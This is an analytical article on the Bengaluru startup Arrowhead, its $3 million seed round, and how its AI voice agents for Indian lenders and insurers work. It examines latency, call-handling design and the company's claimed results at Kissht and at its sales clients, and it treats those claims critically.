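# Arrowhead's $3 million seed round and AI voice agents that sell financial products

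## The January 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Arrowhead is a startup in Bengaluru, India, that makes voice agents, software that can hold a spoken conversation over the phone and act during the call, for example by sending the customer a payment link. It sells mainly to the banking, financial services and insurance sector, known in Indian business as BFSI, where its clients include banks, insurance sellers and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend money without a banking licence. On 7 January 2026 Arrowhead announced a $3 million seed round led by Stellaris Venture Partners, which specialises in young companies. A seed round is an early sale of shares to investors, usually a startup's first to a venture capital firm.

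Recorded menus and scripted bots have handled short, routine calls for years. Arrowhead offers AI voice agents for long sales calls, which it says can last up to 20 minutes. The software explains a health policy or a loan and tries to close the sale. Devyani Gupta, the company's co-founder and chief executive, argued in the funding announcement that Indian firms built large human sales teams because labour seemed cheap, then had to deal with training, staff turnover, uneven results and mis-selling. (Mis-selling means selling a financial product through false or incomplete information, or to someone it does not suit.) The announcement appears most fully in StartupTalky's *Arrowhead raises $3M led by Stellaris to build human-like Voice AI*. Whether software does better on those counts is an empirical question, and nearly every figure about Arrowhead comes from the company, its customers or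 its investors, with some people belonging to two of these groups.

### The terms

The $3 million came to about Rs 27 crore, or 270 million rupees, according to philippineselectionph's *Arrowhead Raises $3 Mn To Scale Voice AI For BFSI Sales*, a blog's repost of a report by the Indian startup news site Inc42. Inc42 described the round as Arrowhead's first institutional one, meaning the first with a professional fund among the buyers. Alongside Stellaris came five angel investors, individuals who put in their own money:

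- Kunal Shah, founder of the payments app CRED
- Madhusudanan R, co-founder of the financial software firm M2P
- Keyur Rajiv Kashikar, an executive at the insurance seller Turtlemint
- Pramod Mohandas, an executive at the digital lender Kissht
- Shadab Shamim, also of Kissht

Arrowhead said it would spend the money on its core AI models, its technology and sales teams, and raising the share of calls that end in a sale. Inc42 reported that most of the money would go to hiring and technology, and that the company planned to add staff in engineering, data science, customer support and client acquisition and to fine-tune its AI model in-house.

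The coverage included no valuation, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the company the investors bought. A 20% stake for $3 million would value the company at $15 million after the investment, while a 10% stake would value it at $30 million.

The date of the round is slightly uncertain. Outlook Business' *Voice AI Start-Up Arrowhead Raises $3M Led by Stellaris* reports that the company announced it on a Wednesday, which fits 7 January, the date given in the deal database behind Briter's *Arrowhead*. But the job site Uplers, which advertises openings at Arrowhead, dates the $3 million to August 2025. Both could be right, since startups often close a round months before they publicise it. If the money arrived in August, the investors could not have based their decision on the growth that Arrowhead reported for August to October 2025.

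The sources disagree more widely about how much Arrowhead had raised before. Inc42, in the reposted text, put the earlier "pre-seed" money at around $20,000. Venture Intelligence's *BFSI focused Voice AI startup Arrowhead raises $3-M* put it at approximately $320,000. Venture Intelligence, a database of Indian deals, links to Inc42's article as one of its sources, and the two figures differ only by the leading 3, so one is probably a typing error or a later correction of the other. The larger sum seems more plausible for a three-year-old company with engineers to pay, but that is a guess.

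### Investors who are also customers

According to Entrepreneur India's *Voice AI Startup Arrowhead Bags USD 3 Mn Funding Led by Stellaris*, "all the angel investors are existing customers of the company." StartupTalky has nearly the same line, and Outlook Business wrote of "customer-investors". The three reports are almost certainly based on one announcement, so they should count as one source.

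An executive whose firm has used Arrowhead's agents on its own customers knows how many calls ended in a sale and how many in a complaint, and outsiders don't. If that executive then buys shares, the investment is better evidence of the agents' quality than one from someone who has only seen a demonstration.

It is hard to judge how much better. The customers are companies while the investors are individuals, and nobody has published how much each angel invested. A small personal investment could reflect enthusiasm or just mild curiosity. The client list that Arrowhead released in January, which was not complete, includes Kissht and Turtlemint but not CRED or M2P. The claim that Shah and Madhusudanan are customers therefore rests on that one line in the announcement.

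The double role also makes a customer's later praise weaker evidence, because a customer who owns shares gains when the product looks good. Up18 News' *Arrowhead AI Voice Agents Now Handle 40% of Inbound Customer Support Calls* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 press release from Arrowhead about its work for Kissht. One of the people vouching for the results is "Shadab", a product owner at Kissht. He is apparently Shadab Shamim, the angel investor, and Arrowhead did not mention any shareholding. Arrowhead's revenue growth has the same problem, because it includes fees from Kissht and Turtlemint, and executives at both firms own part of Arrowhead.

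However, Mohandas, the other Kissht angel, has endorsed a competitor despite his stake in Arrowhead. On RevRag AI's website (2026), he credits that company's agent with cutting the number of people who abandon Kissht's sign-up process by over 40%. Kissht buys from both companies. Testimonials may also be easy to get in this industry.

### From checking calls to making them

Gupta studied at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and worked as a consultant at BCG. Her co-founder, Vengadanathan Srinivasan, is a software engineer with more than ten years' experience at companies including Amazon Web Services, Rippling, Uber and Airbnb. According to most accounts, they founded Arrowhead in 2022, but Arab Founders' *India-Based Startup Arrowhead Raises $3M Seed Round to Scale AI Sales Agents* gives 2023, which looks like a mistake. The company has legal entities in India and the United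 States but does most of its work from India. Uplers lists 20 employees.

Arrowhead's first product analysed recordings of human sales calls and flagged mis-selling. The founders switched to voice agents that make the calls themselves only in late 2024. This history comes from RevRag AI, which published a comparison of the two companies in November 2026 and lists an Inc42 feature from the previous month among its sources. RevRag AI is a competitor, so it is not an ideal source, but it had nothing obvious to gain by inventing a history that makes Arrowhead look conscientious. The account also fits with Gupta's complaint about mis-selling by human teams.

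Because of the late switch, the voice agent business was little more than a year old by January 2026. Its sales could therefore have grown several times over, as the growth figures measure, while the business stayed small.

Inc42 sorted the agents' work into three groups. For lenders, they sell loans and chase overdue payments. For insurance clients, they sell health, life and motor policies and call customers whose policies are due for renewal. The third group, which Inc42 called securities, covers mutual funds and fixed deposits (savings locked in for a set term). These conversations are very different. A renewal call goes to someone who has already bought the product, whereas an agent selling a new health policy may have to explain cover and exclusions from a 20-page document.

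In January the agents spoke Hindi, English, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada and Bengali, and could switch languages during a call. Arrowhead told Inc42 that this keeps customers on the line who would hang up on a human seller who spoke their language poorly. By November RevRag AI counted ten languages on Arrowhead's website, with Marathi, Gujarati and Malay added. Malay is for customers in Malaysia, where Arrowhead had a large bank and a debt collection firm as clients, though India remains its main market.

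At the time of the round, Arrowhead claimed more than 50 customers across India and Southeast Asia, including Bank of Baroda's card business, Aditya Birla Capital, Paytm and InsuranceDekho. The list also includes customers outside finance, such as Tata 1mg, an online pharmacy, and upGrad, which sells online courses. According to RevRag AI, about 80% of Arrowhead's revenue comes from banking, financial services and insurance.

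Arrowhead's main selling point to all of them is its conversion rate, the share of people contacted who go on to buy. This figure depends heavily on who counts as contacted. If a lender has 1,000 leads (possible customers), 400 of them answer the phone and 20 take a loan, the conversion rate is 2% of leads but 5% of answered calls. Comparisons are also usually relative. Arrowhead claims conversion "up to 45% higher" than human agents achieve, which would raise a lender's rate from 2% to at most 2.9%.

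### The growth claims

Arrowhead said in the announcement that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew fivefold from August to October 2025. ARR is a company's current subscription or contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate. A client who signs up at $10,000 a month immediately adds $120,000 to ARR, even though the company receives only $10,000 in the first month. Inc42 reported that revenue had grown fourfold "over the last few months" and attributed this to more contracts going live.

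These two claims can both be true. ARR rises as soon as a contract starts, while revenue comes in over the following months, so ARR should be higher than revenue when a company is signing contracts quickly. The claims probably also cover different periods.

The bigger problem is that Arrowhead did not disclose absolute numbers to Inc42, so neither multiple has a known starting point. Fivefold growth could mean going from $50,000 a year to $250,000, or from $1 million to $5 million, and in the first case a single large client could account for all of it. Arrowhead's pricing also raises some doubt about whether the revenue is "recurring". According to RevRag AI, Arrowhead charges for each minute of connected call, at a rate that falls as the client commits to more minutes a month. Committed minutes provide fairly dependable income, but income from additional minutes depends on how many calls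 the client chooses to make. Multiplying a busy month's revenue by twelve would therefore overstate the yearly figure, and Arrowhead has not explained how it calculates that figure.

Arrowhead's other striking claim was that every proof of concept it had taken part in led to a live deployment. A proof of concept is a small trial that a customer runs before deciding on full use. Voice AI Space's *Arrowhead*, a directory entry, repeats this claim as a "100% conversion", which refers to trials that became contracts, not to borrowers or policyholders who bought something.

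The company did not say how many trials its perfect record covers. The record would be impressive over 50 trials but much less so over eight, and trials still under way presumably do not count as failures. IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026) reports a survey of Indian organisations by Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, and the voice software company Krisp. It found 31% using voice AI in limited production and only 13% using it at scale across several kinds of customer contact. The survey counted organisations, so it gives no failure rate to compare with Arrowhead's, but it suggests that going live is often a modest step, after which the agent may handle one type of call for one team. In Arrowhead's favour, RevRag AI notes that it agrees the measures of success with the client before a trial begins and uses them to decide whether the agent goes live, which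 makes it harder to call a poor result a success afterwards.

One client on Arrowhead's list, the large NBFC L&T Finance, has publicly confirmed the relationship. L&T Finance launched a contest for AI startups in October 2025. According to The Week's *L T Finance Ltd. Launches 'Pitch Point' a Competition for AI Startups* (2025), it offered each of two winners Rs 25 lakh (2.5 million rupees, or about $28,000), the chance to explore a proof of concept, and talks about a possible investment by the L&T group's innovation fund. Arrowhead was one of the winners. A year later, in a press release carried by Netindia123 as *L&T Finance's Pitch Point Launchpad for AI Start-ups* (2026), the lender described Arrowhead as its voice AI partner "across different verticals" (lines of business). L&T Finance was promoting the next edition of the contest, so it had good reason to present the first as a success,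 and it gave no call volumes or sales results. Still, it said publicly that the relationship had outlasted the contest, which is stronger confirmation than exists for most names on the client list.

### The roadmap, eleven months on

In January Arrowhead set out plans for the following 12 to 18 months, a period that ends between January and July 2027. The progress so far is uneven:

- The company planned deeper conversation models for financial services. It has since built its own small language model, which Gupta announced in September 2026, and a speech model called Fletch, for which it claims 14 languages. It has not cut its ties to outside suppliers, though: RevRag AI found OpenAI, Groq, ElevenLabs and Deepgram on the list of firms that may process data for Arrowhead.
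- It planned to handle tens of thousands of calls at the same time with latency below 500 milliseconds. (Latency is the delay between the end of the customer's speech and the start of the agent's reply.) Gupta said in September that latency had fallen from about one second to around 500 milliseconds, so Arrowhead has roughly met that half of the target. Its product page makes the more cautious promise of under one second in nine cases out of ten. Arrowhead gave no count of simultaneous calls in the September release.
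- It planned a single system across calls, chat and messaging. In November RevRag AI still classed Arrowhead as phone only. RevRag AI sells exactly this combination and so has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the claim would be easy for any buyer to check.
- It planned "emotion-aware" agents, without defining the term. Neither the September release nor RevRag AI's comparison lists such a product.
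- It told Inc42 that it would expand further in Southeast Asia and into the Middle East within a year. Fletch's languages include Indonesian, which fits the first aim. Arrowhead has named no client in the Middle East in either its January or its September announcement.

The most detailed results Arrowhead published in 2026 come from Kissht's customer support line, where its agents answer incoming calls and have nothing to sell. Customer support was not among these plans, since the company raised its money to make sales calls.

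## How the agent handles a call: Kissht's support line

Kissht lends to Indian consumers through an app called Ring. In September 2026 Arrowhead published results from its voice agents' first two months answering calls to the app's support line. The agents take two kinds of call. Customers either want to know why Kissht rejected their loan application, or have a request about cancelling a mandate (a standing permission for the lender to debit their bank account) or about a No Objection Certificate (the lender's letter confirming that a borrower owes nothing more).

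Arrowhead and Kissht described only parts of the system, but those parts fit the usual design for phone agents, which engineers call a cascade. One program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads the reply aloud. An agent that sells insurance goes through the same steps.

### One call about a rejected loan

Suppose a woman calls at nine in the evening to ask why Kissht turned down her application. Before the call connects, the software fetches her customer record and application status, so she doesn't have to keep confirming basic details. Up18 News reports that Arrowhead linked its agents to Kissht's customer database and to its dialler, which routes the calls, to make this possible. Fetching the record early also avoids a database search during the conversation, which would lengthen the silence before a reply.

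Her voice arrives as poor audio because a traditional phone line carries only 8,000 samples of sound a second. This removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f". Wamda's *Inside HeyBreez’s proprietary voice AI stack built for Arabic-speaking markets* (2026) reports that HeyBreez, a startup with offices in Amman and Dubai, tests all its models on audio of this quality. (Wamda's investment arm owns part of HeyBreez.) The three-stage cascade is a simplification, since HeyBreez divides a phone agent into nine components, including noise removal and telling one speaker from another. L&T Finance, the lender that calls Arrowhead its voice AI partner, describes two more layers in its account of voice agents. One carries sound in both directions, and the other manages the session, including timeouts, errors and the switch between the bot and a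 human.

The software then has to detect that she has finished her question. The simplest method is a timer that runs whenever she is silent. Most working systems set it between 300 and 600 milliseconds, according to *Designing Voice Assistants*, a guide from Smallest.ai, which sells voice models. A longer timer makes the agent less likely to interrupt her while she is looking for a word, but it delays every reply. People reading out an account number often pause for longer than 300 milliseconds between groups of digits.

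Rayvoc, another vendor, recommends adding a model that judges whether the words so far make a complete request, such as "What's my balance?" rather than just "What's my". Rayvoc claims this saves 300 to 500 milliseconds per turn and reduces interruptions. Engineers at Webex, Cisco's calling and meetings business, combine several signals, including the sound and the transcript, as they explain in *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations*.

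Speech recognition can produce a partial transcript while the caller is still asking her question and correct it as more words arrive. Smallest.ai estimates that sending these partial transcripts straight to the language model saves 200 to 400 milliseconds.

The language model receives the transcript, the conversation so far, her record and the lender's rules, and writes a reply one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Arrowhead built its own orchestration layer, the software that coordinates all the stages and controls what goes into the model and what comes out. Outlook Business reported that this layer keeps track of long conversations, adds the wording that regulations require, adapts the script during the call and provides a fallback when the conversation goes off course.

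*BFSI Voice Bots*, a guide from the Indian language and speech model developer Sarvam AI, warns that a financial agent must explain loans and eligibility without ever seeming to guarantee an outcome. On this call, the agent can pass on the reason in Kissht's records, but it shouldn't promise that a second application will succeed.

Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. It can start on the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second.

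Most of these calls end there. About 12% go to a human, either because the agent can't resolve the request or because a rule requires a transfer. The specialist gets the customer's details with the call, so the customer doesn't have to explain the problem twice.

### Where the time goes

People leave very short gaps when they talk to each other. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, with averages for individual languages ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. That is too short to plan a sentence, so people prepare their answer while the other person is still speaking.

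Callers give software somewhat longer to reply. Sahaj Garg of the dictation company Wispr told the software podcast SE Radio (2026) that a delay of 500 to 600 milliseconds tends to be tolerable in voice applications. Engineers at Salesforce say that callers lose the thread or assume the system has broken down when the delay reaches 1.5 to 2 seconds.

The delays of all the stages add up, so the total can easily reach two seconds. In *Latency in voice AI*, Gribben gives the example of an agent that finds the status of an insurance claim in 500 milliseconds while the customer waits two and a half seconds to hear it. Twilio, which sells phone and messaging services to developers, describes the latency a fairly simple agent should have achieved in November 2025 in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*. The guide gives a target and an upper limit for each of the three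 main stages. This table's network and processing row comes from the engineering blog geetpurwar.

| Stage | Target (ms) | Upper limit (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 350 | 500 |
| Language model, to first token | 375 | 750 |
| Speech synthesis, to first sound | 100 | 250 |
| Network and processing | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 925 | 1,650 |

The targets add up to a little under a second, about the delay Arrowhead started with at Kissht. The upper limits add up to a pause long enough to make callers suspect a fault. Both totals are too low if a vendor starts measuring only when the silence timer runs out. A 300-millisecond timer would then raise the first total to 1,225 milliseconds.

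Gupta credited Arrowhead's own small language model with halving the delay to around 500 milliseconds. The language model is the obvious place to save time because it takes the most time and varies the most. The geetpurwar blog gives 350 milliseconds to the first token for an optimised small model and 1,000 or more for a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable).

However, the other three stages in the table take 550 milliseconds even at their targets, so the total would exceed 500 even if the language model were instant. Products from well-known suppliers would also leave little time for the language model, at least in the versions covered by a 2026 guide from Future AGI, which sells testing tools. The guide lists 100 to 200 milliseconds for a first partial transcript from Deepgram and 250 to 400 for speech from ElevenLabs. At the fastest of those speeds, with 100 milliseconds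 for the network, only 50 would remain. So either Arrowhead also sped up the other stages, or its 500 milliseconds doesn't cover the caller's whole wait.

The second possibility is plausible because Arrowhead uses the 500-millisecond figure for two different measurements. The Kissht announcement gives a latency of about 500 milliseconds per conversational turn, which seems to mean the whole wait. But RevRag AI, citing Arrowhead's product page, reports 500 milliseconds as the time to first token and a total delay of under one second at the 90th percentile. Arrowhead bases these figures on more than 100,000 measurements.

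Time to first token is the delay before the language model produces its first piece of text. *Benchmarks*, from the voice-agent software company LiveKit, also measures the time to the first complete sentence, because the agent can't start talking until then. A model that opens with a short fragment can produce its first token well before its first complete sentence.

The median and the 90th percentile summarize delays that vary from one reply to the next. Suppose an agent's ten replies in a call take 400, 420, 450, 480, 500, 520, 560, 650, 950 and 2,400 milliseconds. The median is 510, since half the replies are faster and half slower. The 90th percentile is 950, since nine of the ten replies take that long or less. This agent could truthfully advertise "about 500 milliseconds" and "under one second at the 90th percentile", although the caller waited 2.4 seconds for one reply.

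Garg thinks people judge a system by its slowest replies, roughly those at the 95th to 99th percentile. If he is right, neither of Arrowhead's numbers measures what callers care about most. A 20-minute sales call might contain 60 agent replies, and a 90th percentile of one second allows six of them to take longer, with no limit on how much longer.

The product page and Gupta's remark can both be accurate if each measure was 500 milliseconds, but at different clients or in different months. But if the figure refers only to the first token, callers typically wait longer than 500 milliseconds, and Arrowhead is further from its January target of under 500 milliseconds than Gupta's remark suggests.

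A fast reply also helps only the callers who stay to hear it. Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists, analysed more than 450,000 incoming calls handled by 503 of them. According to ANI's *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), most hang-ups came in the first seconds, before the caller had interacted with the AI. The AI's settings explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-up rates. Greetings that named the business, disclosed that the receptionist was an AI and ended with a question were correlated with fewer hang-ups, but businesses that write careful greetings may differ in other ways too.

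### Interruptions, mixed languages and long documents

An agent has to keep listening while it speaks. If the caller interrupts, the software must stop the audio, drop the rest of the reply and record how much she heard. Without that record, the language model's next reply may rely on a sentence she never heard.

Phone networks make this harder. Tripathi (2026) warns in *Best Speech-to-Speech Voice Agent APIs* that the signal of an interruption can arrive 400 milliseconds after the caller starts speaking, and both sides talk over each other until it does. Tripathi writes for Exotel, a phone services company whose systems Arrowhead's agents can use. Stopping too readily is just as awkward. Many listeners say "haan" or "hmm" to show that they are following, and an agent that stops each time will never finish explaining a health policy.

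Indian callers also mix languages within a sentence. Our customer might ask "Mera loan reject kyun hua, CIBIL score toh theek hai", which is Hindi with several English words and means "Why was my loan rejected when my credit score is fine?" The speech recogniser has to handle both languages at once. If it is set up only for Hindi, it may turn "reject" into a similar-sounding Hindi word, and the language model will answer the wrong question. The synthesiser has to pronounce English words naturally in a Hindi sentence.

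One way to deal with this is to translate. Elastic, a search software company, describes an agent that uses Sarvam AI's models to talk with callers in their own language but searches only in English. The lender then needs only one set of documents and instructions. But translation takes time and can lose the exact meaning of a financial term.

Newer recognisers handle mixed speech directly. Meta released one in September 2026 that supports five major Indian languages, as Prokerala's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026) reports. Meta explains that a recogniser becomes more accurate the longer it waits before committing to a word, but waiting delays its output. Its model waits longer for difficult words than for easy ones.

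Developers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate, which counts the words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. A rate of 10% means about one mistake in a ten-word question, which matters if the word is "reject" but may not if it is "please". Meta says its model ranked first on the streaming leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, on 1 September 2026. According to Enterprise DNA, SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, claims that its voice model transcribes 1.5 to 2 times better than products from Deepgram and ElevenLabs, but the company used its own test recordings.

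A lender can't tell from this how well a speech recogniser will understand a Tamil speaker on a bad line. Analytics India Magazine lists dialects, languages with little training data, and noisy places like autorickshaws and small grocery shops as the weak points of voice AI in India. Smallest.ai also warns that development teams often underestimate the effect of background noise. The best test is probably to run the recogniser on a lender's own recordings and count the errors in each language. Arrowhead asks new clients for call recordings, according to Voice AI Space, so it has the material for such a test. The Kissht announcement doesn't include an error rate.

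Answering a question about a rejected loan takes only a few fields from a customer record. Selling health insurance is harder, since the answer to "Does this cover my father's diabetes?" may be on page 14 of a 20-page policy document. The usual method is to split the document into passages in advance and search them during the call. Elastic's agent searches by both keyword and meaning, so it can match a question about "sugar problems" to a passage on diabetes. The software then gives the question and the best matches to the language model, which uses them to write its answer.

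If the search finds the clause that covers diabetes but misses a three-year waiting period some pages later, the agent will describe the cover accurately but still mislead the customer. Current language models could read all 20 pages, perhaps 13,000 tokens, on every turn, but long inputs slow them down. According to Rayvoc, a small model with short instructions is often faster and better at completing the task than a frontier model with 4,000 tokens of instructions. Storing a processed copy of the document between turns, as Webex does with common instructions, removes some of the delay.

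### What Arrowhead builds and what it buys

Arrowhead has built its own orchestration layer, small language model and speech synthesis model, Fletch. RevRag AI dates the launch coverage of Fletch to 30 October 2026 and reports that the model can switch languages mid-sentence. Arrowhead published the Kissht results more than seven weeks earlier, so the callers in those results may well have heard a different synthesiser.

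Arrowhead hasn't said how large its language model is or whether it trained the model from scratch. A company with about 20 employees more likely started from a freely available model and trained it further on financial calls, which would be sensible. A small model replies sooner because it does fewer calculations for each token.

It may also make more mistakes. Daily's *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* tested language models in conversations of 30 turns. Six months earlier, no model had scored above 95%. This time three got everything right, but Daily found all three too slow for a voice agent. A developer can give up some accuracy for speed, or try to get both by running a small model in parallel with a large one, as the software consultancy WebRTC.ventures describes. Arrowhead and Kissht limited the agent to two kinds of call, which makes the work much easier for a small model.

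The four suppliers named in Arrowhead's data processing agreement could together provide every stage of the cascade. Deepgram is best known for speech recognition and ElevenLabs for speech synthesis. OpenAI sells access to its language models, and Groq runs other developers' models on fast chips.

Kissht's calls may not pass through all four suppliers. Arrowhead could be keeping some as backups, or for clients and languages that its own models don't yet serve. But speech recognition isn't on the list of what Arrowhead has built, so it probably buys that stage from Deepgram or another supplier. A lender that cares where its customers' voice data goes would have to ask which suppliers handle its calls.

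A single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound, can replace this chain of components. Twilio's guide says it processes the whole exchange without intermediate steps. It can respond to a caller's tone, which a transcript loses, and it has fewer handovers where delay can build up. Large developers are also making their voice products faster. SpaceXAI cut the time to first sound of its Grok voice model from 1.25 to 0.70 seconds, according to Enterprise DNA. OpenAI reports that its live voice system replies in under a second, but says long sessions require extra engineering because the model has to carry a growing record of the conversation.

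The cascade's big advantage for a lender is that it produces text between the stages, which software can check. If Kissht wants to block a sentence or transfer a caller who uses a certain word, the orchestration layer can do so before any sound goes out. A speech-to-speech agent can run a transcriber alongside the model, but the caller may hear a sentence before it is checked. Tripathi also argues that many failures come from the phone network and the links between systems, and a better model doesn't prevent those.

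If speech-to-speech models become cheap, fast and easy to control, much of what Arrowhead has built will lose value, though its call scripts, links to lenders' systems and knowledge of how borrowers talk will probably remain useful.

### The Reserve Bank rule and the money rule

If a customer mentions the Reserve Bank of India, Kissht's agent always transfers the call to a human specialist at once, without trying to answer. The Reserve Bank regulates lenders and runs an ombudsman scheme for customer complaints, so a caller who mentions it may be about to make one, and a careless reply could become evidence in a dispute.

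The rule is easy to apply and audit. The agent will sometimes transfer a caller who only wanted to know about interest rates, which takes a few minutes of a specialist's time. The rule also fails if the speech recogniser misses the words. A customer who threatens to go to "the ombudsman" or "consumer court" means much the same thing, but Arrowhead didn't mention any rule for those phrases. Arrowhead said the same transfer rules apply at all hours, but Kissht's specialists don't work around the clock, so a caller who mentions the Reserve Bank at nine in the evening presumably has to wait until morning.

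The other rule is for an agent the two companies were still developing in September. It will answer questions about monthly instalments, late fees, duplicate deductions and early repayment. Its instructions include the phrase "money facts, absolute", which means it must never calculate, estimate or round a financial figure itself.

Suppose a borrower asks how much it would cost to close a loan on Friday. A current language model can easily do the sum, but the correct answer depends on the fee, the tax on the fee, the interest up to Friday and whether yesterday's payment has cleared. If one of those is missing, the model may give a precise but wrong number, and the borrower may pay it and find the loan still open. Under the rule, the agent reads out the figure from Kissht's system. If the system has no figure, the safe course is to hand the call over.

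Arrowhead describes this as an instruction, and a language model doesn't always follow instructions. A stricter design would compare every number in the written reply with the customer's record before the synthesiser speaks it. The cascade makes that possible, but Arrowhead hasn't disclosed whether it runs such a check.

### The results after two months

By the second month, the agents were handling 40% of all incoming support calls and completing about 88% of those without a human, or about 35% of all calls. Human staff handled the rest, including the calls the agents transferred to them.

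Since the agents take only two kinds of call, those two must make up at least 40% of customers' calls to Kissht. That is plausible for a lender that turns down many applicants, and it partly explains the high completion rate. The agent can't reverse a rejection, so it can only explain the decision and end the call, and a human in the same position could do little more.

The 88% is in line with what other companies claim. Aissist.io's *New 2026 Benchmark Maps AI Customer Service Performance Across Six Industries* (2026), a vendor's press release that draws on more than 40 sources, found headline resolution rates between 67% and 90%. Vardhan's *Karta AI Raises $3 Million* (2026) reports that Karta AI, a Bengaluru startup that automates support calls for banks and lenders, claims a rate of about 70% at one home-loan company. Karta's figure covers borrowers who want account statements or the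 release of their property documents, so the lower rate doesn't mean its product is worse. The 35% of all calls is not unusual either. Business Standard's *AI handles 35 per cent of all NoBroker conversations* (2026) reports that in August the founder of NoBroker, an Indian property site, gave the same share for its AI agent.

A completed call may still leave the customer's problem unsolved. Arrowhead describes the 88% as "resolved" in its announcement, while Suraj Shetty, Kissht's head of customer experience, spoke of calls "getting handled without needing a human at all". A call can also end without a human because the customer hangs up, or believes a wrong answer and calls back two days later. Arrowhead published no figures for repeat calls, complaints or hang-ups. If one in five of the 352 callers rang again and reached a person, the agents would have resolved 28% of calls instead of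 35%.

The agent's average handling time was about 30% lower than that of human specialists with comparable queries, but Arrowhead didn't specify whether the average includes transferred calls, which end early for the agent. Suppose a human takes five minutes on average and the agent three and a half. If the agent's average includes 48 transfers of one minute each, the calls it completed itself took about 3.8 minutes on average, 23% less than the human average.

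Gupta converted the 30% into an equal saving on each fully automated call by assuming that a minute of the agent costs the same as a minute of a person. The real saving depends on what Kissht pays per minute for each. It also has to cover the cost of transferred calls, where Kissht pays for both the agent and the person.

Shetty said the customer experience "held steady" but gave no score. SquadStack, another Indian voice AI company, reports that customer satisfaction at the streaming service STAGE was 83 to 84% with human agents, 79 to 81% with AI agents, and 84 to 85% with the two together. A company might well call a drop of three or four points, like the one from human to AI agents at STAGE, "steady" in a press release.

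The handling time comes from "Shadab", the product owner who is probably one of Arrowhead's angel investors. The 40%, the 88% and the remark about customer experience come from Shetty, who isn't listed among the investors, so his figures are better evidence, though his job still gives him an interest in the project's success.

Kissht also benefited from close support. The teams met every day from the start, Arrowhead's staff reviewed live conversations, and Kissht worked directly with the founders. Arrowhead has more than 50 customers and can't give each of them that much attention, so a typical client may see weaker results.

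The most convincing benefit is that the agent answers calls after hours. About 20% of Kissht's support calls come between 8 pm and 8 am, and many of those callers used to wait until the next working day. For a simple question, an adequate answer right away is better than a good one the next day, so this benefit depends little on how well the agent talks.

Such figures can mislead employers. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed them.

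Arrowhead and Kissht mentioned no job cuts, and the two cases differ in other ways. But the Australian bank mistakenly judged how much work its staff had left by what the bot was doing, and readers could make the same mistake with Kissht's percentages. A weekly count of the calls that reached Kissht's human staff before and after the launch would be a much better guide, but the announcement didn't include one.

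## What Arrowhead reports from its sales calls

Persuading people to buy is harder than answering Kissht's callers, and Arrowhead has published less about it. Its claims cover four deployments. The claims about three of the deployments come from the January announcement, which omits how many people were called and how many bought. Two of those three customers are anonymous.

| Customer | Claimed result | Compared with | Who reports it |
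|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed large financial institution | 45% higher conversion on health insurance | Human agents | Arrowhead, in StartupTalky |
| Unnamed financial services company | Renewal rate up 20%, with every customer called | A time when staff couldn't call everyone | Arrowhead, in StartupTalky |
| Paytm | Up to 45% higher conversion, up to 15 times as many customers reached | "Previously" | A Paytm vice president, in StartupTalky |
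| Tata 1mg | 15% higher conversion | Human callers on the same leads | RevRag AI, from Arrowhead's case study |

### The four deployments

Arrowhead's agents now handle full-length health insurance sales calls at the unnamed institution and have completely replaced manual calling. No human team is left there, so the 45% presumably comes from a trial before the switch or a comparison with the humans' past results.

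A comparison with past results also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime. For example, India scrapped its 18% goods and services tax on individual health and life insurance on 22 September 2025, in the middle of the three months in which Arrowhead's ARR grew fivefold. An agent that started selling this insurance in October had a cheaper product to offer than a human had in August. Arrowhead hasn't said when this deployment began, so the tax cut may not have affected its results.

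The institution's decision to stop using human callers is also evidence, but mainly about profit. If the AI agents cost much less than the human callers, the switch could make sense even at a lower conversion rate.

The renewals customer used to have too few staff to call everyone whose policy was due for renewal. Arrowhead's agents called them all, and the renewal rate rose by 20%, or "about 20%" in Outlook Business. It is unclear in both versions whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. A 50% renewal rate would rise to 60% in the first case and 70% in the second.

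Because this customer is anonymous, readers also can't tell whether it has a stake in Arrowhead's success. The customer could be Turtlemint, where one of the angel investors works, or a company with no such connection.

Paytm's result comes from Shrey Agarwal, a vice president there, who isn't among the announced investors. That makes Agarwal a more reliable source than most. But "up to 45%" describes only the best case, and it would still be true if conversion rose by 45% in one campaign and fell by 10% in another. Agarwal also compared the results with what Paytm achieved "previously", without mentioning human agents, so the old method could have been a human team, a simpler bot or a mixture.

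The two Paytm figures, 15 times as many customers reached and a 45% higher conversion rate, probably don't describe the same campaign. Together they would multiply sales almost 22 times, and Arrowhead would have had good reason to advertise that. Paytm's 45% and the unnamed institution's 45% could also be the same result reported twice, since Paytm sells insurance too, but the announcement's wording makes this unlikely.

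The Tata 1mg result is the most informative of the four because both sides worked the same leads, so neither could do better just by getting better customers. It is also the smallest of the three conversion figures, a third the size of the other two. Stricter comparisons often find smaller effects, which may explain the gap. But Tata 1mg is an online pharmacy, outside the sector Arrowhead mainly sells to, and its calls may leave less room for improvement.

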